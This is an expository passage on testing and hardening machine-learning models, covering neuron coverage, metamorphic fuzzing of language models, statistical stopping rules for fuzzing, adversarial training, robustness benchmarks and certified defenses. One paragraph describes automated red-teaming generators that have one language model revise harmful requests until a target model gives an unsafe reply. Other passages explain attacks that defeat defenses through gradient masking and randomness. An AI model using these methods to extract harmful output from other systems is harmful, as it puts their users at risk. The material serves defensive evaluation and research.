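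A smaller experiment shows how trying to raise coverage can distort a test suite. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit that the model classified correctly and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The model then labeled 45% of the images as eights. Eights already activate more neurons than other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to push the images toward an eight. The researchers also ran DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, and found that many of the driving scenes these produced were completely white but kept their original steering labels. A blank image doesn't show which way to steer, so a "failure" on one isn't evidence of a fault in the model.

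*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults early papers attributed to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search that accompanied the coverage measure. A direct comparison supports this explanation. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with ordinary gradient-based attacks. The coverage-guided method was less effective, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022).

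*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes over a dozen measures that other researchers designed to improve on neuron coverage. One divides each neuron's range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, compares the activity a test causes with the activity the training data caused. NLC, from 2023, drops thresholds and instead adds up how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together, over the whole test suite.

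Kim and colleagues illustrate a flaw in NLC with a single neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger test suite gets a worse score. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also object to judging coverage by the number of faults found, since a suite of only rare cases may expose many faults while leaving ordinary behavior untested.

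In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several of these measures on language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise, so the measures were responding to novelty rather than to errors. The measures tracked variety better, ranking test suites correctly in 26 of 33 setups for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. Using coverage to guide the search produced 4.56% more adversarial examples according to the abstract and 3.35% more according to the introduction, which is a small gain for the computation needed to measure every neuron in a large model. Testers can use neuron coverage to detect a repetitive test suite, but a high score is not evidence that a model is sound.

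### Fuzzing language models

Most fuzzing of language models ignores the neurons and works only with text. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists applications that include testing for invented facts, unfairness and errors by autonomous agents. Cho and colleagues built a tool, LLMorph, that works as follows:

1. Seed. It draws 1,000 examples at random from each of four datasets, covering question answering, logical inference, sentiment and the relations between people or things named in a text.
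2. Mutate. It applies 36 metamorphic relations. Ordinary code handles 15 of them, such as adding typing errors. For the other 21, a language model called Hermes 2 rewrites the text.
3. Run. It gives the model under test both versions, with the same instructions.
4. Judge. If the answers are fixed labels, it compares them directly. For free text, a small language model scores how similar the two answers are in meaning, from which LLMorph decides whether the answer has changed.

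In about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, the average failure rate was 18%. The researchers checked 967 of the reported failures by hand (the paper also gives the number as 937) and found that only 62% were genuine. The most common cause of false failures was a bad mutation. For example, one changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which made the question too garbled to be a fair test. The automatic judge also made mistakes. It often treated equivalent ways of saying "unknown" as different, and it treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, although both are true.

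The judge also misses some failures, because Cho and colleagues set its cutoffs to keep 75% of the real failures in a preliminary sample. The three models are now old, and newer ones would probably fail less often. False alarms would then make up a larger share of the reports unless the mutations and the judge also improved.

Safety testing uses similar tools to look for harmful answers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists several, including Garak, PyRIT and HarmBench. Garak scans a model for about 100 types of weakness, PyRIT automates multi-turn conversations, and HarmBench has compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. In some generators, a second language model writes a request, reads the reply and revises the request until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The oracle is often another language model that grades each reply as safe or unsafe.

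A judge's errors matter most when real failures are rare. Let p be the share of replies that are really unsafe, s the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. It then flags 5.85% of all replies, nearly six times the true share, and only about 15% of its flags are correct. A tester can use replies graded by hand to measure s, the share of unsafe replies the judge catches, and f, the share of safe replies it flags. If the judge flags a share q of new replies, the true unsafe share is p = (q − f)/(s − f), assuming its error rates are the same on those replies. A generator that keeps whatever the judge flags will also learn to produce safe replies that the judge wrongly flags, so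 people still need to check the failures it finds.

### Using the failures

A confirmed failure is evidence against accepting a model if it matters for the intended use and happens again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28% failed all ten times, though 62% failed at least six.

Testers can also save the failing inputs and rerun them as a regression test whenever someone changes the weights, prompt or chat template. Cho and colleagues suggest automating this test and raising an alarm if the failure rate rises significantly. Developers can train the model on its failures too, but those inputs need correct labels. For example, an all-white driving scene labeled with its original steering angle would teach the model a meaningless association.

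Fixing a fault in a model is harder than in ordinary software, where a failed test usually points to a particular piece of code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that the cause may lie in billions of weights, trained on data the tester has never seen. A company that uses someone else's model may have to reword its prompts or filter the outputs instead.

A list of failures doesn't show how common they are in normal use. LLMorph's average failure rate of 18% depends on which relations its developers chose, since the rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%. Counts from a directed search are even less informative because, as Pei and colleagues note, a tester can produce any number of failing images by making tiny changes to one.

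A test suite also covers only the properties that someone thought to write down. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a question and its paraphrase passes a consistency test. Cho and colleagues used datasets with known answers, so they could measure how often metamorphic tests missed wrong answers. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of their tests, and the metamorphic relations flagged only about a quarter of those cases. Finding the rest required the correct answers, which metamorphic testing is meant to do without.

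## What a fuzzing campaign that finds nothing shows

A fuzzer can run for days without finding a bug, so the tester has to decide when to stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer is used in certifying medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so each researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme argues that statistics can guide this decision better. No number of clean runs can prove that a program has no bugs, but testers can use them to estimate how likely the next run is to find one.

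### Residual risk and two quantities above it

Three quantities describe a campaign that has found no bugs so far:

- The *residual risk*, r, is the probability that the next test input exposes a bug not yet found.
- The *discovery probability*, m, is the probability that the next input covers something no earlier input has covered.
- The *coverage rate*, U, is the number of new coverage elements the next input will cover on average. A coverage element is a small piece of the program, such as a block of instructions that always run together.

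They always stand in the order

r ≤ m ≤ U.

Here each bug counts as its own coverage element, so an input that crashes code that has run safely before still covers something new. Every input that exposes a new bug therefore adds coverage, so r can't exceed m. Many other inputs add coverage without exposing a bug. An input that adds coverage counts once toward m and once per new element toward U, so m can't exceed U.

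Suppose one input in 100 reaches a function that no test has run yet. Each of those inputs runs all 20 of the function's blocks, and one in 50 of them causes a crash. The discovery probability is then 0.01, the coverage rate is about 0.2, and the residual risk is 0.0002. Testers cannot count undiscovered bugs but can record coverage, so they usually estimate the discovery probability or the coverage rate and treat the result as an upper bound on the residual risk.

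### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on a similar problem during the Second World War. German naval operators picked three-letter keys from a book, some far more often than others, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a key he had not seen before. He estimated this as the number of keys seen exactly once divided by the number of messages. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, simulates this. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 412 used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

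Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, carried it over to fuzzing, with test inputs in place of animals. If f₁ is the number of *singletons*, elements that exactly one run has covered, then after n runs

U ≈ f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose each run covers a particular element with probability p. The chance that exactly one of n runs covers it is n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the element adds p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the estimate on average. The chance that all n runs miss it and the next one covers it is p·(1 − p)ⁿ, which is very slightly smaller. Summed over all elements, the estimate is therefore just above the true coverage rate on average.

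With 50 singletons after 100 million runs, the estimate is 5 in 10 million. At 1,000 runs a second, the campaign takes about 28 hours, and the tester can expect a new element roughly every 33 minutes from then on.

A simpler calculation ignores coverage but assumes that the tests are independent and that the fuzzer draws them all in the same way. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. For 100 million clean runs, the limit is about 3 in 100 million.

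That is about a seventeenth of the Good-Turing figure, which also includes new code without bugs. For a purely random fuzzer, the rule of three gives a tighter limit on bugs whenever there are more than three singletons. The Good-Turing estimate is still useful because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code.

### Counting runs instead of singletons

The Good-Turing estimate is less reliable for fuzzing because code runs in long connected stretches, so a single run that enters a new part of a program can add a thousand singletons at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) therefore count the runs that contain at least one singleton and divide that number by n. They adapted the idea from statisticians who had studied Chinese poetry, in which rare characters often occur together in one line.

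They illustrate the difference with an imaginary program. Most inputs take a path of 20 to 30 blocks, but a few take one of about 1,000. The fuzzer first enters the long part at run 100 and returns to it at run 190:

| Runs so far | Singletons | Runs with a singleton | Good-Turing estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
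| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

At run 100 the Good-Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. The new estimate barely changes and can never go above 1.

A singleton stops being one as soon as another run covers it, so a simple version of the method would have to store which blocks every run covered. Lee and Böhme avoid this by grouping the singletons by the run that found them. After each new run, the program removes the singletons that have now been covered twice and starts a group for any blocks covered for the first time. The formula uses the number of groups that still have members. The method can also ignore blocks whose coverage follows from that of their neighbors, which removed 43% of the blocks on average.

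The authors tested both estimates on eight real programs from FuzzBench, a standard collection for comparing fuzzers. They used AFL++ with its coverage guidance switched off, so that the inputs were random. Each campaign ran for 48 hours, and they checked the estimates from the first 24 against what later runs discovered. The new estimate's error was typically about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The next table shows when a tester would have stopped, in minutes and averaged over 20 campaigns, after choosing a discovery probability low enough to accept:

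| Program | Acceptable discovery probability | Reached in fact | Good-Turing | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 10,000 | 328.5 | not within 24 hours | 348.2 |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| Libpng | 1 in 10 million | 291.7 | 565.1 | 539.3 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

The gain is largest in programs where one run covers many blocks together. There was little to gain on Libpng. On Libpcap, where random inputs discovered almost nothing, both estimates were far off.

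Even a low estimate of discovery probability can be far above the actual risk. Lee and Böhme also fuzzed four programs with bugs that random fuzzing could find within a day. The new estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high, and Good-Turing was about 125 to 3,600 times too high. Lee and Böhme describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but their figures show a factor of 3 for one program and 10 to 20 for the others. These errors are on the safe side, since they lead a tester to fuzz for too long.

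### Fuzzers that change their own odds

The inputs of a coverage-guided fuzzer, also called a *greybox* fuzzer, are not independent, because each input it keeps affects which inputs it generates next. This dependence is called *adaptive bias*. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so it does not apply, for example, to the 12 million clean runs that Ibrahim and colleagues made on the GGUF loader.

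The overflow in the earlier model file example needed two changes, a false length and extra bytes. Suppose a mutation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making each change. Starting from the original file, the fuzzer makes both at once in 1 of 100 million tries. Once it has kept a file with the false length, tries that start from that file succeed 1 time in 10,000. The bug has become much easier to find during the campaign, but an estimate that averages over all the runs so far won't reflect this. The number of singletons can also fall without new discoveries becoming less likely, because when the fuzzer reaches a rare block, it mutates that input many times and soon covers the block again.

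In *STADS*, Böhme reported that the estimates worked reasonably well even with AFL, a greybox fuzzer, and improved as a campaign went on. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded that estimators built for random fuzzing systematically and substantially understated the risk for greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

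They proposed estimators that correct for this, and Lee and Böhme later tested two of them on the same eight programs. One restarts its count of singletons whenever the fuzzer keeps a new input. Its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. The other keeps a separate record for each saved input and weights these records by how often the fuzzer picks each input. Its estimates were about 70 times too high on average, or 33 times after Lee and Böhme replaced singletons with groups. The choice of estimator can therefore change the result for a greybox campaign by a factor of 100,000. The second estimator is the safer choice, but its result is not a precise measurement.

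### The cost of the next bug

A tester who is not convinced by a clean campaign can buy more computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time required exponentially more machines, with each additional bug multiplying the number needed.

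The figures for larger fleets are estimates rather than measurements. They come from dividing the times recorded in single campaigns, as if two machines were the same as one machine twice as fast. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real fleets would need more computing than estimated.

The explanation is that a few bugs are easy to hit and a great many are very hard. If a run has a probability p of exposing a particular bug, n runs expose it with probability

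Q(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to 0 while n is much smaller than 1/p and close to 1 when n is much larger. Suppose the remaining bugs have chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 2 million, 1 in 4 million and so on. Each doubling of the runs then adds about one bug, and ten more bugs take about 1,000 times as many runs. Böhme and Falk's simulations with chances spread in this way produced curves much like the measured ones. The pattern would not hold if all the bugs were equally hard to find or if only one remained.

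Attackers also need many more machines to find more bugs. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a company finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs using 2.5 million. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 5 million machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month. With 250 million machines, the attacker would find at most five. When asked about these results, security researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, since better mutations and feedback can reduce the machine time needed by orders of magnitude. The paper's figures do not apply to an attacker with a better fuzzer or an agent that reads the source code.

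Testers can also estimate how much of the program their fuzzer could ever reach, using a formula devised by the biostatistician Anne Chao. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of elements already covered, where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. In an example from The Fuzzing Book, a fuzzer had found 61 different execution traces after 200,000 inputs, and the formula gave an estimated total of 65.5. After another 200,000 inputs, the fuzzer had found 67, which exceeded the estimate.

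*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) questions whether anyone knows how accurate such estimates are for large programs, because nobody knows the true totals. The researchers plan to generate 100 artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. They will also check whether an estimate changes when the tester groups the runs into intervals of a different length. It should not, but it did in a 2024 study of a related use of these estimators. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a popular stopping rule, which is to trust the estimate once as many elements have been seen twice as have been seen once. Neither paper has results yet. Both papers concern total coverage rather than residual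 risk, but estimates of either predict the unseen parts of a program from the rarely seen ones.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would describe only inputs drawn the way the fuzzer draws them, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately. Suppose a model server crashes only when four particular bytes of a request have one exact value. Four bytes can take 256⁴ values, or about 4.3 billion, so a random request has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of crashing the server. A campaign of 100 million random requests has only a 2.3% chance of finding the bug. After a clean campaign, the rule of three correctly puts the failure rate below 3 in 100 million, and the true rate is over 100 times lower. But an attacker who reads the source code can see the value and crash the server on the first attempt.

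More fuzzing would eventually find this bug. At 1,000 requests a second, a random fuzzer needs about 50 days on average, and about 150 days for a 95% chance of finding it. Coverage guidance helps a lot if the program checks the bytes one at a time, because the fuzzer can keep each correct byte and needs about 256 tries for the next. It doesn't help if the program compares all four bytes at once, although some fuzzers can copy the expected value from the comparison. Neither method works for a longer value that the program stores only as a digest. Someone who planted a backdoor would likewise know its trigger, but a tester would have to guess it.

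This is an old objection to statistical claims about software. Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who contrasted programs with bridges in 1992. A bridge responds smoothly to load, so engineers can test a few critical points and draw conclusions about the rest, but a program can behave correctly on one input and fail on a very similar one. Böhme replies that species statistics do not assume smoothness, and that typical programs do not resemble constructed counterexamples that have one branch almost no input reaches. I find this convincing for accidental failures but much less so for security, because an attacker needs only one such branch and will look for it.

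Böhme limits the estimate to the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer that is no more efficient, will find something the tester missed. The estimate leaves out bugs that the tester's fuzzer cannot trigger. In Böhme's example, an Android app fails only when the battery is low, a condition the fuzzer cannot simulate. The estimate also leaves out failures that the oracle cannot recognize, so the estimated risk could keep falling even if a server leaked one user's conversation to another in every run.

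## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Random tests rarely produce the input an attacker would choose, so developers who expect an attacker can train the model on deliberately chosen inputs. Most research on this kind of training concerns image classifiers, because a small change to a picture is easy to define and hard for people to see. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel.

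The developer first chooses a *perturbation set*, the changes to an input that they assume an attacker can make. For CIFAR-10, it usually contains every change that moves each pixel's color values by at most 8 out of 255. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit and write it as ε = 8/255, because programs rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

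### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss, where the loss is high if the model gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average of the *worst* loss within the perturbation set S:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x an image, y its correct class and δ the attacker's change. E stands for the average over the training data. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with an attack called *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual settings for CIFAR-10:

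1. Add a random change within the limit of 8 to every number in the image.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising each number slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set, by cutting any total change above 8 back to 8.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved ten times.
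6. Calculate how the loss on the attacked image depends on the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

δ ← proj_S( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)) ),

where α is the step size, here 2/255. If a number starts at 100 and the random change raises it to 105, the first step takes it to 107. A second step in the same direction would take it to 109, which projection cuts to 108. Step 6 is the outer update, the same as in ordinary training except that it uses the attacked image. The ten extra steps make each round of training about nine times as expensive.

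A linear model is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model has three inputs and weights (2, −1, 0.5), and answers "cat" if the weighted sum is positive. For a cat with inputs (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. This is the model's margin, the amount by which the right answer wins. An attacker who can move each input by 0.1 lowers the first and third and raises the second, since its weight is negative. The margin falls by

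0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35,

which leaves −0.05, and the model no longer answers "cat".

The outer update uses the common loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) and a learning rate of 1. It adds about 0.51 times the attacked input, (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), to the weights, which become (2.10, −0.74, 0.55). The margin on the original cat rises to 0.44. The same attack now reduces it by 0.34, to 0.10, so the model classifies the attacked cat correctly.

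The more inputs a model has, the more effective a chosen change is compared with a random one. If all 3,072 inputs had weights of equal size, the attacker's small changes would all lower the margin. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and their effect would typically be about 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072). A model can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail on an adversarial example whose changes are no larger.

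Dividing the margin by the sum of the weights' sizes gives the smallest change per input that can alter the answer, here 0.3/3.5, or about 0.086. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes training methods that estimate this distance for a network, using gradients in place of the weights, and try to increase it directly. The estimate is accurate only where the network is nearly linear. Increasing the distance for one image can reduce it for another, so a method called DyART focuses on the images with the smallest distances.

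### TRADES and cheaper training

The objective above uses only attacked images, which tends to lower accuracy on clean ones. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the trainer adjust the balance. It minimizes

L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max_{δ ∈ S} KL( f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far the attack can shift the model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model distinguishes only cats from dogs, and an attack lowers its probability for the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, a common setting, the total is 1.24, over nine tenths of which comes from the second term. The second term does not use the correct label, so it can be low even when the model is consistently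 wrong, which only the first term penalizes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes less computation because it replaces the ten small steps with one large one. Training with it can fail abruptly, which researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that accuracy under a many-step attack can fall to almost zero within a few passes through the data. Meanwhile, accuracy under the one-step attack rises, sometimes above accuracy on clean images. A developer who tested only with the training attack would think that the model had improved.

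Teymourian and colleagues trained a model with attack steps of 8/255 and tested it with one-step attacks of other sizes. It held up well at 6/255 but did much worse at 2/255, a smaller change in the same direction. They attribute this to the fixed step size used in training. The model learns to give the right answer where the training attack lands, but not at the smaller changes along the way.

One remedy is to start from a random change, as PGD does. Another is to vary the step size, as SORA does. SORA also compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it. In one run, the two began to point in different directions about 50 batches of images before the collapse showed in the accuracy figures. Training already calculates both gradients, so comparing them adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse on every dataset and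 network they tried.

### Measuring robustness

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If the attack fails on an image, a stronger one might succeed, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true share. Many published figures were much too high because researchers used weak attacks.

AutoAttack, from 2020, is a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD, and the third searches for the nearest point at which the model's classification changes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, using only the model's scores. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers retested over 50 defended models and got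 lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack results. It excludes defenses that use randomness or run an optimization when they classify an image, because these often score misleadingly high under standard attacks.

A common reason for such scores is *gradient masking*, in which a model gives the attack no useful gradient although adversarial examples still exist. In the linear cat model, for example, multiplying the weights by 1,000 raises the margin on the original cat to 300. The model's probability for the wrong answer is then about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so PGD starting from that image has no direction to follow and reports a failure. But multiplying the weights doesn't change which images the model gets wrong,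 and moving each input by 0.1 still defeats it. Talluri notes that even TRADES can mask gradients under some settings.

Randomness can have a similar effect, because a gradient calculated with one set of random numbers may be useless with the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. When Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) did this to a 2025 defense in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, its robust accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% under AutoAttack to 17.3%.

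Averaging over the randomness is an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. RobustBench aims to list the lowest credible figure for each model, so it accepts results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack's. Adaptive attacks take expert work and differ from one defense to the next, so no leaderboard can standardize them.

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes the method behind the leaderboard's best models. After adversarial training, the method replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average itself, which removes small disturbances but could also hide the gradients that attacks use. The paper therefore introduces an attack that avoids relying on the values the method would erase. This attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but the paper reports that much of the method's benefit remained. The test used a small network rather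 than the record-setting one.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, so readers can't see how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table's last column gives the average difference in accuracy on clean images over only the 90 robust models for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary model of the same design.

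| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Best model, clean accuracy | Best model, robust accuracy | Average loss against matched ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

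CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. "Best" means the highest robust accuracy.

The averages include older models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. Nobody has published the accuracy that the CIFAR-10 robustness record holder reaches with ordinary training, so its own loss of accuracy is unknown. It misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, almost 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinarily trained model of any design. A company that rarely faces attacks could easily lose more from these extra errors than it gains from robustness.

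The matched comparison may also understate the loss in clean accuracy. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used extra training data, and an ordinary network given the same data might have scored higher than the published baseline. However, an ordinary network has almost no accuracy under these attacks, so the models that lose a few points of clean accuracy become much more robust.

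### More data and newer records

The newest model in VanillaBench dates from 2024, but 75.28% still appears to be the highest published accuracy for CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% in 2026, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.13%. They generated extra training images with a diffusion model and also trained the classifier to imitate some of that model's internal values.

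*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy without any adversarial training. The network's internal units influence one another like coupled pendulums. Because they start in random states, the network had to be tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, so the result isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Randomized defenses have often failed under later attacks, so it is too early to count this result as a record.

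Most of the recent progress has come from generated training images. Huang and colleagues list earlier CIFAR-10 models whose robust accuracy was 55% with no generated images, 63% with one million, 67% with 20 million and 71% with 50 million. The models also differed in network and length of training, so the generated images do not explain the whole gain.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% robust accuracy in 2024 with 300 million generated images. They fitted a formula to many smaller training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then available. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed, since the prediction assumes existing methods.

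Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some changes within the limit had made the picture look like something else. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. A model with 100% robust accuracy would have to label such pictures by what they showed before the attack.

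Extra data helps less when training isn't adversarial. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, against masks, noise, blur, changes of style and other visible alterations. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2, trained on a carefully selected collection, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many pictures.

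### Certificates and randomized smoothing

A *certificate* is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer on a particular input. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Adversarial training provides no certificate because it tries only some of the possible changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the model confidently mistakes a truck for a ship, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all similar pictures.

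*Randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in its present form in 2019, can certify any classifier without examining its weights:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy and answer with the class that gets the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate a value p that the winning class's true probability under this noise almost certainly reaches or exceeds.
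4. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change for any ℓ2 change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula can be derived by assuming that the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at a distance d from the image. Noise pushes a copy across the boundary only if it moves the copy more than d toward it, so the copies stay on the right side with probability p = Φ(d/σ). Solving for d gives σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape and the same p, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

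The vote is a random sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The noise is independent from copy to copy, so the rule of three applies here, unlike in coverage-guided fuzzing. If all 300 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, which gives an R of 1.16. A thousand unanimous votes raise R to about 1.37, and 100,000 raise it only to about 2.0. Every certified answer therefore requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. Adding more noise increases R for the same p, but also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

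*Lipschitz-bounded networks* give a certificate after a single run. Their designers restrict each layer so that the network's scores can change at most L times as fast as the input. If the winning class leads by a margin M, no ℓ2 change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the answer, so with L = 1 and M = 1 the certified distance is about 0.71. Brau and colleagues note that this method does not work for standard attention layers, which language models and many newer image models use, because nothing limits how fast the layers' output can change.

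Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy measured under attack. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, AOL, with 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes up to 108/255, or about 0.42. LipNeXt's own networks improved on most earlier results but did not beat AOL at this distance without generated training images. The best adversarially trained model in VanillaBench has a measured accuracy of 87.28% for slightly larger changes. The gap arises partly because proofs can underestimate robustness and partly because restricted networks classify less accurately. An undiscovered attack might also lower the measured figure.

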